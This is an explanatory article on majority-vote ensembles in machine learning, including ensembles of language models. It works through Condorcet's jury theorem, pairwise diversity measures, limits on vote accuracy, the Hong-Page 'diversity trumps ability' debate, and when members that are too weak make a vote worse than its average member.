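# When diversity cannot make up for weak models: ensemble accuracy and the quality of base learners

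## What is an ensemble, and what do "weak" and "diverse" mean?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that all answer the same question, together with a rule that combines their answers into one. The models are called members or base learners. Random forests, which pool the predictions of many decision trees, are a long-established example, and researchers now pool large language models (the systems behind chatbots) in much the same way. Pooling can help because models make mistakes on different questions, so when one is wrong, the others may be right and outvote it.

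How well an ensemble works depends on how accurate its members are and on how much their mistakes fall on different cases. Researchers call the second property diversity, and many have tried to maximise it. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that there is a trade-off between diversity and the quality of the individual models, and that nobody should maximise diversity for its own sake. It is hard to tell when poor members harm an ensemble more than their diversity helps it.

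Most of the theory deals with classifiers. A classifier takes a case, such as an email or an exam question, and picks one answer from a fixed list. A language model taking a multiple-choice test is a classifier in this sense. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong, both measured on cases not used in its training.

The simplest way to combine classifiers is to give each member one vote. With two possible answers and an odd number of members, one answer always gets more than half the votes and becomes the ensemble's answer. With more possible answers, there may be no majority. If five members vote B, B, A, C and D on a four-option question, B wins with two votes out of five, which is a plurality. Writers commonly use "majority vote" for both situations. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen et al., 2023) defines it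 as the most common answer, while *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) counts a vote as correct only when more than half of the members are right. If B is the right answer in the example, the vote is correct under the first definition and wrong under the second, so scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

### Two meanings of "weak"

Boosting methods train ensemble members one after another so that each new one makes up for earlier errors. In boosting, a weak learner does only slightly better than guessing. Schapire, who published the first such method in 1990, credits the notion to Kearns and Valiant, who had asked whether being able to learn slightly better than chance implies being able to learn accurately. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) defines the term exactly for problems with two possible answers. A learning algorithm is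 γ-weak if, for every distribution of the cases, it produces a model with an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ from the same fixed number of examples and with at least the same fixed probability. With γ = 0.01, a model that is right 51% of the time is accurate enough.

Requiring a weak learner to beat guessing on "every distribution" is stricter than the tiny margin suggests. Any finished model that makes even one mistake has an error rate of 100% on the distribution that puts all the weight on that case. Weakness in this sense is therefore a property of the training procedure, not of a single tested model. The procedure must be able to produce a new model that beats guessing on whatever mixture of cases it receives.

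Work on language models uses "weak" more loosely, for a model clearly less accurate than the best one available. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), which studies systems where several models draft answers and another model merges them, warns that a search for diverse models can bring in poorly performing ones, meaning poor relative to the others in the pool. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 language models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. The lowest scorer, Cohere's Command R, got 57.7% right, which is far above the 25% expected from guessing but about 33 percentage points behind the top scorer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%.

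A theorem about members barely better than chance therefore does not directly apply to members that are good but second-rate. The word "accurate" also needs care, because Dietterich's widely used survey, *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, applies it to any classifier that beats random guessing. Command R easily meets that standard.

### Average member, best member, oracle

Whether an ensemble "works" depends on what one compares it with. Take three members, A, B and C, and ten yes/no questions.

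| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9 |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Majority vote | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |
| At least one right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 |

The average member gets 7 out of 10, the mean of 9, 6 and 6. The best member, A, gets 9. The oracle, an imaginary judge who always picks a correct answer if any member has given one, gets 10. The vote gets 8, which is better than the average member but worse than A.

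The majority vote does worse than A because all three votes count equally. B and C outvote A on question 10, correcting its only mistake, but they also outvote A on questions 1 and 2, where A is right. A vote of three beats its best member only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, and here it corrects one and introduces two.

The gain over the best member is the vote's accuracy minus the best member's, here 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The ensemble improvement rate, which Theisen and colleagues introduced, is the share of the average member's error that the vote removes. Here the average error is 0.3 and the vote's is 0.2, so the rate is one third. Because the vote beats the average member but not the best one, papers that report only one of these measures can leave opposite impressions.

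The vote's score depends on which questions each member gets wrong, as well as on the members' scores. If B and C still score 6 out of 10 but fail on the same four questions, the vote fails on those four even though A gets them right. It then scores 6, which is below the members' average. If instead no two members fail on the same question, the vote scores 10 and beats A. Theisen and colleagues show that a vote can make at most twice as many errors as the average member, though they regard ensembles near this limit as pathological and rare in practice.

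The Colombian law test shows the usual pattern at a larger scale. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, and their majority vote reached 84.3%. Voting removed nearly two fifths of the average model's error but still scored six points below Gemini alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, a figure called the oracle score. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively have the answers and that voting fails to extract them. But an oracle score can be this high with very little knowledge, because on four-option questions fifteen independent random guessers would include at least one correct guess about 98.7% of the time.

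The oracle can't be used as a method, since it needs the right answers in advance, but it is still useful as a ceiling. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that outputs one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a chosen model, can't do better than the oracle. The oracle falls short of 100% by the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every member is wrong. For 15 current models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Chen measured 85.0% accuracy for the best model and 97.0% for the oracle.

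The best member has a milder version of the same problem, because we identify it by scoring every member, and the top scorer on one set of questions may owe part of its lead to luck. Kim checked this effect by choosing the best language model on half of the questions and comparing it with the vote on the other half. Votes won more often than when Kim chose the best model with hindsight, but still in only a minority of the comparisons.

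### Diversity of errors

For Dietterich, two classifiers are diverse if they make different errors on new cases. The intuition is clear enough, but turning it into a number is awkward, and Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, found no generally accepted definition. They compared ten statistics. Four of these start from a small table for a pair of members, which sorts the cases by who was right. For B and C in the example it looks like this:

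| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 4 (questions 7–10) | 2 (questions 5, 6) |
| B wrong | 2 (questions 3, 4) | 2 (questions 1, 2) |

Disagreement is how often two members give different answers. On yes/no questions, this happens exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. B and C disagree on four of the ten questions, two that only B gets right and two that only C gets right, so their disagreement rate is 0.4. Double fault is how often both are wrong, here 0.2. B and C each have an error rate of 0.4, so if their errors were independent, the expected double fault would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They therefore fail together slightly more often than they would if their errors were independent.

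Error correlation puts that excess on a standard scale. Write a for the number of cases where both are right, b and c for those where only one or only the other is right, and d for those where both are wrong. The correlation is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which for B and C is (8 − 4) / 24, or about 0.17. It is 1 when two members fail on exactly the same cases and 0 when one member's failure carries no information about the other's. It goes below zero when each tends to be right where the other fails. A and B, who are never wrong together, have a correlation of about −0.27.

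With more than two possible answers, "disagreement" can refer to two different quantities. Two members can both get a four-option question wrong but pick different options. Theisen and colleagues count that as disagreement. Kuncheva and Whitaker don't, and neither does Kim, because they record only whether each member was right or wrong.

When predictions are counted only as right or wrong, a pair's average error rate exactly equals its double fault plus half its disagreement, an identity Kim uses heavily. For B and C that is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Two members therefore can't disagree on more than twice their average error rate. Two nearly perfect models can disagree on very few cases, and a pair with high disagreement may simply be two poor models. Double fault also depends on accuracy. Two members that are each wrong 60% of the time must be wrong together at least 20% of the time, however different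 they are.

Dietterich cites a claim by Hansen and Salamon that an ensemble is more accurate than each of its members if and only if the members are accurate and diverse. A, B and C meet both conditions, since each beats a coin toss and no two make the same set of errors, yet their vote is less accurate than A alone. The claim holds when all members are equally accurate and err independently, which is the case Dietterich goes on to work out and the setting of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. It does not hold in general when one member is much better than the rest.

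The discussion so far concerns votes on labels. Ensembles that predict a number, such as a temperature, usually average their members' predictions, and averages behave more favourably than votes. Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 9, 12 and 15. Their mean is 12, which has a squared error of 4. The members' own squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6, and 10 − 6 = 4. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in the 1990s that the ensemble's squared error always equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean. The ensemble's squared error is therefore never higher than the average member's, and for a given average error, more spread always lowers it. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where the prediction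 of 9 is closer to the true value than the mean is.

Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite this result as the reason why all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error combined with a plain average. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004) explain in *Diversity Creation Methods* that class labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no order or distance between them, so spread around a mean is undefined. Suppose three members answer cat, cat and dog. If the animal is a cat, the majority vote is right, while the members' average accuracy is two thirds. If it is a dog, the vote is wrong, while their average accuracy is one third. The members disagree equally in both cases, so whether disagreement helps depends on the true answer.

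### Where different members come from

Training the same kind of model twice on the same data without any randomness produces identical models, so something has to differ between the members of an ensemble. Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the data. Each sample is as large as the original set but can contain repeats, so on average it misses over a third of the original cases. Random forests apply bagging to decision trees and also limit each branching point to a few randomly chosen input features.

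A deep ensemble combines several copies of one neural network design, each trained from different random starting weights. Brown and colleagues, writing about the smaller networks of their day, reported that researchers generally considered this the least effective way to create diversity, because networks with very different starting weights often ended up making much the same errors. An ensemble can also combine models of different designs or from different developers, as in the Colombian law test.

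A cheaper option with a language model is to ask one model the same question many times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary, and the most common one becomes the final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) compared several answers from one model with one answer from each of several models. Because repeated answers come from the same model, they are equally accurate on average and share that model's consistent errors.

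## Why can many inaccurate voters produce an accurate majority?

The theoretical case for diversity goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two possible answers. He assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p and that the voters are independent, so knowing whether one of them is right gives no clue about the others. If p is above one half, adding voters two at a time (which avoids ties) always makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

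Take three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.648. With 101 such voters it is about 0.98. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (2000), give the figures for smaller groups of independent voters:

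| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Even when voters are independent, their individual accuracy matters a lot. A majority vote of nine voters with accuracy 0.6 is less accurate than a majority vote of three with accuracy 0.7, and it takes about 40 voters at 0.6 to match a single voter at 0.9.

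The gain from extra voters comes entirely from close votes. Start with an odd number of voters, L = 2m + 1, and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only when a single vote decides it. If m of the old voters are right, one short of a majority, two right newcomers rescue the vote. If m + 1 are right, two wrong newcomers spoil it. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiled vote is

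C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1),

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of 2m + 1. Only the last factor can be negative, and it is positive whenever p is above one half. For voters at 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and going from three to five adds about 0.035.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the speed at which the majority's error shrinks. For independent voters with p above one half,

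probability that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2L(p − ½)²).

The error falls at least exponentially with the number of voters. The bound is loose for small groups: for 101 voters with accuracy 0.6, it gives 0.13, while the true error is about 0.02. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 231 voters at 0.6 and about 23,000 at 0.51, because a margin over a coin toss that is ten times smaller requires a group a hundred times larger. Voters who barely beat a coin toss can therefore produce an almost perfect majority if there are enough of them and they are independent.

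### Errors can be better arranged than independent ones

When voters are independent, some of their right votes do not help the majority. Suppose three voters each answer six of ten yes/no questions correctly, for a total of 18 right votes. The majority needs two right votes to get a question right, so a third adds nothing, and neither does a single right vote when the other two voters are wrong. If nine questions get two right votes each and the tenth gets none, every right vote counts and the majority scores 9 out of 10. If four questions get three right votes each and the other six get one each, the majority scores only 4 out of 10, worse than any of the voters.

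Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, call these two arrangements the pattern of success and the pattern of failure, and derive from them the limits for any odd number of voters. The derivation is a matter of counting. L = 2m + 1 voters of accuracy p cast pL right votes per question on average. Every question that the majority gets right uses up at least m + 1 of them, so the majority can't be right on more than a share pL/(m + 1) of the questions. For the lower limit, let w be the share that the majority gets right. Those questions can hold up to L right votes each, and the others can hold at most m. Hence pL ≤ wL + (1 − w)m, which rearranges to w ≥ (pL − m)/(m + 1). Since a share also has to lie between 0 and 1,

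max(0, (pL − m)/(m + 1)) ≤ majority's accuracy ≤ min(1, pL/(m + 1)).

For three voters at 0.6 this gives 0.4 and 0.9, as in the example. The next table compares these two arrangements with some others whose voters are also right 60% of the time.

| Arrangement on ten questions | 3 right votes | 2 right votes | 1 right vote | None | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
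| A good one | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Independent voters, on average | 2.16 | 4.32 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.648 |
| Three identical voters | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Worst | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The arrangements that score 0.8 and 0.4 look the same when the voters are compared two at a time. In both, any two voters are right together on four questions, wrong together on two, and split on the remaining four. Their disagreement (0.4), double fault (0.2) and error correlation (0.17) are therefore identical, yet one majority is right twice as often as the other. The arrangements differ in how often the third voter is also wrong when the other two are, which no pairwise statistic can measure.

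In their earlier paper, Kuncheva and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three voters can each get six out of ten questions right. The majority's accuracy is above the 0.648 expected from independent voters in 12 of them, exactly 0.6 in 11, and below 0.6 in five. With 100 questions there are 36,151 arrangements, of which 41% beat the independent figure and 31% fall below 0.6. These figures count arrangements, and the paper does not establish which are likely in a real experiment. Arrangements with negative dependence (an error correlation below zero) did better on average, but both good and bad arrangements included pairs of voters with every degree of dependence, from the most negative to the most positive.

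How much a good arrangement of errors can add depends on the size of the group. With 101 voters who are each 0.6 accurate, majority accuracy can range from 0.21 to 1. Independent voters already reach 0.98, so the best arrangement adds only about 2 percentage points, while the worst lowers accuracy by 77. (The rule that a vote makes at most twice as many errors as its average member comes from this worst case.) Large groups also have less room for negative dependence. The pattern of success requires the same negative dependence between all pairs of voters, but if L voters all have the same error correlation with one another, it can't be lower than −1/(L − 1), which is −0.5 for three voters and −0.01 for 101.

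How correct votes are spread across questions matters most when voters are wrong more often than not. Three voters who each answer four of ten questions correctly cast 12 correct votes. If two of them are right on each of six questions, the majority is 60% accurate, compared with an expected 35.2% for three independent voters who are each 40% accurate. In a large group whose voters each have accuracy p, below one half, the majority's accuracy can be at most about 2p, so voters who are right slightly more than a quarter of the time could form a majority that is right more than half of the time. Their majority could not be right on every question, because that would require more than half of all votes to be correct.

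### Hong and Page's "diversity trumps ability"

People who argue for diverse groups often cite another theorem, from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their problem solvers search for the best item in a set of possible solutions, such as the most efficient of many engine designs. Each solver starts from some solution, moves to better ones if it can find them, and eventually gets stuck. In a group, the next solver carries on from where the last one stopped, and the search ends only when no one can improve the result. Hong and Page assume that

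- no solver ever moves to a worse solution,
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point,
- for every solution short of the best, some solver in the pool can find an improvement, and
- a single solver has the highest average score.

They then prove that, for some group sizes, a group drawn at random from the pool outperforms an equally large group of the top scorers from a bigger random draw.

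*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, in rising order of value. Solver X can move from a to b and from c to d, solver Y only from b to c, and solver Z only from a to b. X has the best average score but gets stuck at b, and so does a group made up only of copies of X. A group that contains both X and Y always reaches d. The proof of the Hong-Page theorem relies on the same contrast, because a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, while the top scorers from a far larger draw are all copies of the single best one.

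In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both the theorem and its use. She points out that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if two solutions can have equal value. She gives a counterexample with four solutions and three solvers, and repairs the theorem by requiring all values to differ. Her larger complaint is that the repaired theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, which already imply that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best solver alone does not. The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. With a pool of six solvers, it might compare fifty solvers drawn at random with the best fifty of 10,000 draws, which would all be copies of one solver. Page had offered the theorem as advice on hiring, but job applicants are not identical copies of one another.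 Romaniega agrees with Thompson on these points and proves a rival theorem, without copies, in which ability beats diversity.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not need copies. Their solvers searched 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and every solver had its own three step lengths for looking ahead. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5 on average and groups of the ten best reached 92.6. But the random solvers were only slightly weaker individually. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so the simulation hardly tests what happens when diverse members are much weaker.

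Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The groups she picked for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses her objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but sees considerable value in her point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, still explains the result by diversity and concludes that researchers need a clearer idea of how to measure it. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and found them unsuited to exploring the trade-off between diversity and ability. They think diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable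 evidence of when.

Whoever is right about the theorem, it concerns search rather than voting. In Hong and Page's model, one solver finding an improvement is enough, because all the solvers rank solutions in the same way and the next one continues from the better solution. In a majority vote, a member who alone is right gets outvoted. Hong and Page's group is closer to the oracle than to a vote, because it can recognise a better answer when one of its members finds it.

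### Where would the favourable errors come from?

Condorcet's theorem assumes independence, and the more optimistic limits assume something harder to achieve. To reach the upper limit, the members would have to spread their correct answers so that a bare majority is right on as many questions as possible. Members trained separately have no way to do this. Ordinary training reduces each member's own errors, and it gives a mistake that makes the ensemble wrong the same weight as one that the other members outvote.

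The members also tend to learn from the same or overlapping data, and a case that is hard for one, such as a blurred photograph, is usually hard for the rest. Even assuming that their errors are independent is therefore optimistic. Members with correlated errors act like a smaller number of independent voters, so the exponential bound no longer applies to them.

Kuncheva and Whitaker describe the errors of real classifiers as positively dependent more often than not, with some cases easy for nearly every member of an ensemble and others hard for nearly every member. They add that strongly negative dependence is difficult to achieve in practice with more than two classifiers. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, also consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems and their benefits usually out of reach. Kuncheva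 later plotted pairs of classifiers by how much they agreed and how often they erred. Better ensembles are mathematically possible in one part of the diagram, but no pairs from her simulations or experiments with real data fell there. She found that the accuracy of the individual members was the leading factor in improving an ensemble.

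## How weak is too weak for a majority vote?

Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. On a yes/no question, a voter who is right with probability 0.4 is wrong with probability 0.6, so a majority of such voters is wrong as often as a majority of 0.6 voters is right. The majority of nine independent voters at 0.4 is wrong 73.3% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Hoeffding's bound also reverses. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that when each voter is right with probability p below one half, the majority of L voters is right with probability at most exp(−2L(½ − p)²), which shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

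For identical, independent voters, the threshold is therefore one half. But the members of a real ensemble are more accurate on some cases than on others, so an average accuracy above one half does not guarantee that a majority vote will help.

### Better than chance is not enough

Suppose the members screen medical scans, half of which show a disease. A member's true positive rate is the share of diseased scans it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy scans it flags. It beats a coin toss if its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. A vote among such members is not always more accurate than the members themselves, even if they are nearly independent. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, describes the contrary assumption as a common misconception. Schapire's 1990 proof shows that a training procedure can build an accurate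 model out of weak ones, but it does not show that a plain vote can.

Zhu's argument starts by counting flags. If the members' average true positive rate is 45%, a diseased scan collects flags from about 45% of them. The exact share varies from scan to scan, but if the members are only weakly correlated within each class, the variation fades as the collection grows. In a very large collection, practically every diseased scan then falls short of a majority, and the vote misses it. The same reasoning applies to healthy scans and the false positive rate. With equally common classes, the error of the vote approaches one of these limits:

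| | True positive rate below 50% | True positive rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate above 50%** | 100% | 50% |
| **False positive rate below 50%** | 50% | 0% |

The error of a large vote jumps when the members' average true positive rate or false positive rate crosses 50%, which Zhu calls a phase transition. If the members beat guessing, a large vote improves on the average member only if the true positive rate is at least 50% and the false positive rate is at most 50%. For example, with a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 25%, the average member misses 55 of 100 diseased scans and raises false alarms on 25 of 100 healthy ones, an error rate of 40%. A very large vote calls every scan healthy and errs 50% of the time.

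The result applies to large collections, and smaller ones can do better. If the members are independent within each class, a vote of nine members with these rates errs only about 34% of the time, because it still flags 38% of the diseased scans and raises false alarms on just 5% of the healthy ones. The vote falls behind the average member at about 70 members. The problem is the cut-off of one half, since diseased scans still collect visibly more flags than healthy ones. A rule that called a scan diseased whenever more than 35% of the members flagged it would become almost perfect as the collection grew.

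The assumption of weak correlation is optimistic. Zhu considers it more realistic for random forests that all pairs of members share the same correlation. The variation between scans then never disappears, however many members the ensemble has, and the theorem no longer applies. A rough calculation for this case, which Zhu labels speculative, suggests much stricter requirements at a correlation of 0.7. The true positive rate must be very high or the false positive rate very low, and even then the vote gains little more than four percentage points.

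### The threshold applies to each case

Cases can be divided by more than their true class. Members do worse on blurred scans and on unusual forms of the disease, whatever the class. The division can go down to single cases. If the members come from the same random training procedure, each case has its own probability that a new member gets it right, and the members' errors on that case are independent. Condorcet's theorem and its reverse then apply to each case. A large vote gets a yes/no case right if this probability is above one half and wrong if it is below.

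Suppose members are right with probability 0.9 on half of the cases and 0.3 on the other half. Their average accuracy is 0.6, the same as that of the voters whose majority reached 0.98 with 101 votes. Here the vote gets worse with every pair of members added:

| Members | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easy half | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1 |
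| Accuracy on the hard half | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.562 | 0.549 | 0.5 |

As the number of members grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of cases on which a member is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share of cases on which the probability is exactly one half. The members' average accuracy does not appear in this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same problem for human voters as a tension between independence and competence. Votes are independent only after one fixes everything the voters have in common, such as shared evidence. On some questions that evidence is misleading, and the voters are then more likely wrong than right.

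A few votes may not reveal where the curve is heading. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, studies repeated yes/no answers from one randomised model and constructs five sets of questions on which a single answer is right exactly 75% of the time. The accuracy of a vote on each set follows from the majority formula:

| How often a single answer is right | 1 vote | 5 votes | Very many votes |
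|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 3/4 of the questions, never on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always on 2/3, 25% on the rest | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90% on 7/10, 40% on the rest | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Always on 7/12, 60% on 5/24, 20% on 5/24 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Always on 24/49, 51% on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The curves can change direction because extra voters matter only when the vote is close. Accuracy settles after a few votes on questions that each voter gets right 90% or 20% of the time, but keeps changing for much longer on questions at 40% or 60%. On the set with questions at 90% and 40%, accuracy therefore rises up to five votes and falls with every later pair.

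In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trained a neural network to tell melanomas from benign growths and made an ensemble by switching off random parts of the network on each run. As they added runs, overall accuracy showed no clear trend, but it rose steadily on the images that an unlimited ensemble would get right and fell steadily on the others. They also proved that, for classification error, good ensembles eventually keep getting better and bad ones keep getting worse. Cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities instead of the final label, improved on both groups of images.

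### A condition that stops a vote from hurting

Members can therefore be too weak on some cases without spoiling the vote, as long as they are strong enough on others. Theisen and colleagues turn this into a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly drawn case. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

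The left side counts cases where the vote is right although at least a share t of the members are wrong. The right side counts cases where half or more of the members are wrong although at least a share t are right. Competence requires the left side to be at least as large as the right for every minority share t.

The proof that a competent ensemble does at least as well as its average member takes three steps.

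1. On a case with W below ½, the vote makes no error, while the average member's error is W. The vote saves W, which is the share of members in the minority.
2. On a case with W of ½ or more, the vote errs at worst, while the average member's error is W. The vote costs at most 1 − W, which is again the share in the minority.
3. The average size of a minority is the area under the curve that shows, for each t, how often the minority is at least t. Subtracting costs from savings gives

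average member's error − vote's error ≥ ∫₀^½ [P(t ≤ W < ½) − P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)] dt.

Competence says that the bracket is never negative, so the vote's error can't exceed the average member's.

The members with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 break the condition. In a large ensemble of them, W is about 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.7 on the other half, so for t = 0.2 the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is ½. Voting lowers the error rate by 0.1 on the first half and raises it by 0.3 on the second, so overall accuracy drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Zhu's screening example fails in the same way, with W at 0.25 on healthy scans and 0.55 on diseased ones.

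Competence keeps a majority vote from doing worse than its average member, but not from doing worse than its best. Members A, B and C in the ten-question example satisfy the condition, yet their vote is less accurate than A alone. Competence also doesn't determine how much a vote gains, which Theisen and colleagues relate to the ratio of disagreement to average error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter condition, under which voters must be right with probability ½ + ε at least as often as with probability ½ − ε, for every ε. Under that condition, adding voters never lowers the majority's accuracy, although accuracy still stays below 1 if some questions are misleading.

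Theisen and colleagues tested for competence on held-out data and found it in random forests, in simpler classifiers built on random features, and in neural networks that classified images or film reviews, including some tested on deliberately corrupted images. They also tested 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, on seven language tasks. The condition held on five and failed slightly on two, and they think these failures may be noise from small test sets. Each ensemble pooled models of a single kind, so the checks provide little evidence about ensembles that mix strong models with much weaker ones.

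### The worst case is twice the average error

Without competence, the only remaining limit on the majority vote's error is twice the members' average error. On a question with one right answer, the vote can fail only if at least half of the members are wrong, so the members average at least half an error on each question the vote gets wrong.

Theisen and colleagues give two examples that can come arbitrarily close to this limit. In one, slightly fewer than half of the members are always right and the rest are always wrong, so the average error is just over 50% and the vote's error is 100%. In the other, every member can be accurate. For example, if 50 of 101 members never err and the other 51 fail on the same 10% of cases, every member is at least 90% accurate and the average error is about 5%, but the vote errs on 10% of cases. Requiring a minimum accuracy from each member does not prevent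 this, because a bare majority can still make identical mistakes.

The limit is looser for questions with several acceptable answers, because the correct votes can split. If three of nine members give one acceptable answer, two give another and four agree on a wrong one, the wrong answer wins with less than half of the votes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that, with up to ℓ acceptable answers, a plurality vote's error is at most ℓ + 1 times the voters' average error.

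### With many answers, the rival is the most popular wrong one

When there are more than two options but only one is right, it is the wrong votes that can split, and members can then help a vote even if they are usually wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to this setting. If independent voters choose the right answer with a higher probability than any single wrong one, the probability that it wins the plurality approaches 1 as the group grows. With k options and evenly scattered errors, any accuracy above 1/k is enough. They calculated how often the right answer wins outright, without a tie:

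| Chance of voting for the right answer | Chance of voting for each wrong answer | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 34% | 33% for each of two | 26.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| 40% | 35% and 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 30%, 20% and 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| 35% | 20% for one, 15% for each of three others | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

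With 101 voters, a group whose members are 35% accurate does better than either group at 40%, because the right answer has a larger lead over the most common wrong one. Voters who are 34% accurate with three options are above the threshold of 1/3, but the right answer's lead is so small that even 1,001 of them together pick it outright less than half the time.

One can simplify the vote by counting only the votes for the right answer and its strongest rival. If their probabilities are p and w, the right answer gets a share p/(p + w) of these votes, which is above one half exactly when p is larger than w. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate a share of 0.75 for four options, p = 0.5 and evenly spread errors. They also point out that a plurality vote is never less accurate than a strict majority vote on the same answers, since an answer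 with more than half of the votes wins under both rules.

Scattered errors help for the same reason, and one tempting wrong answer removes the benefit. If voters are right 40% of the time on a three-option question and all their errors fall on one wrong option, a vote among three of them is right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy falls towards zero as more join. If the errors split evenly between the two wrong options, three voters reach 42.4%, and accuracy rises towards 100% as more join. Liu derives the difference for three voters at any accuracy. It comes from cases where two voters are wrong and one is right. Concentrated errors always outvote the right answer in these cases, but scattered errors produce a three-way tie half of the time, and a random tie-break then picks the right answer one time in three.

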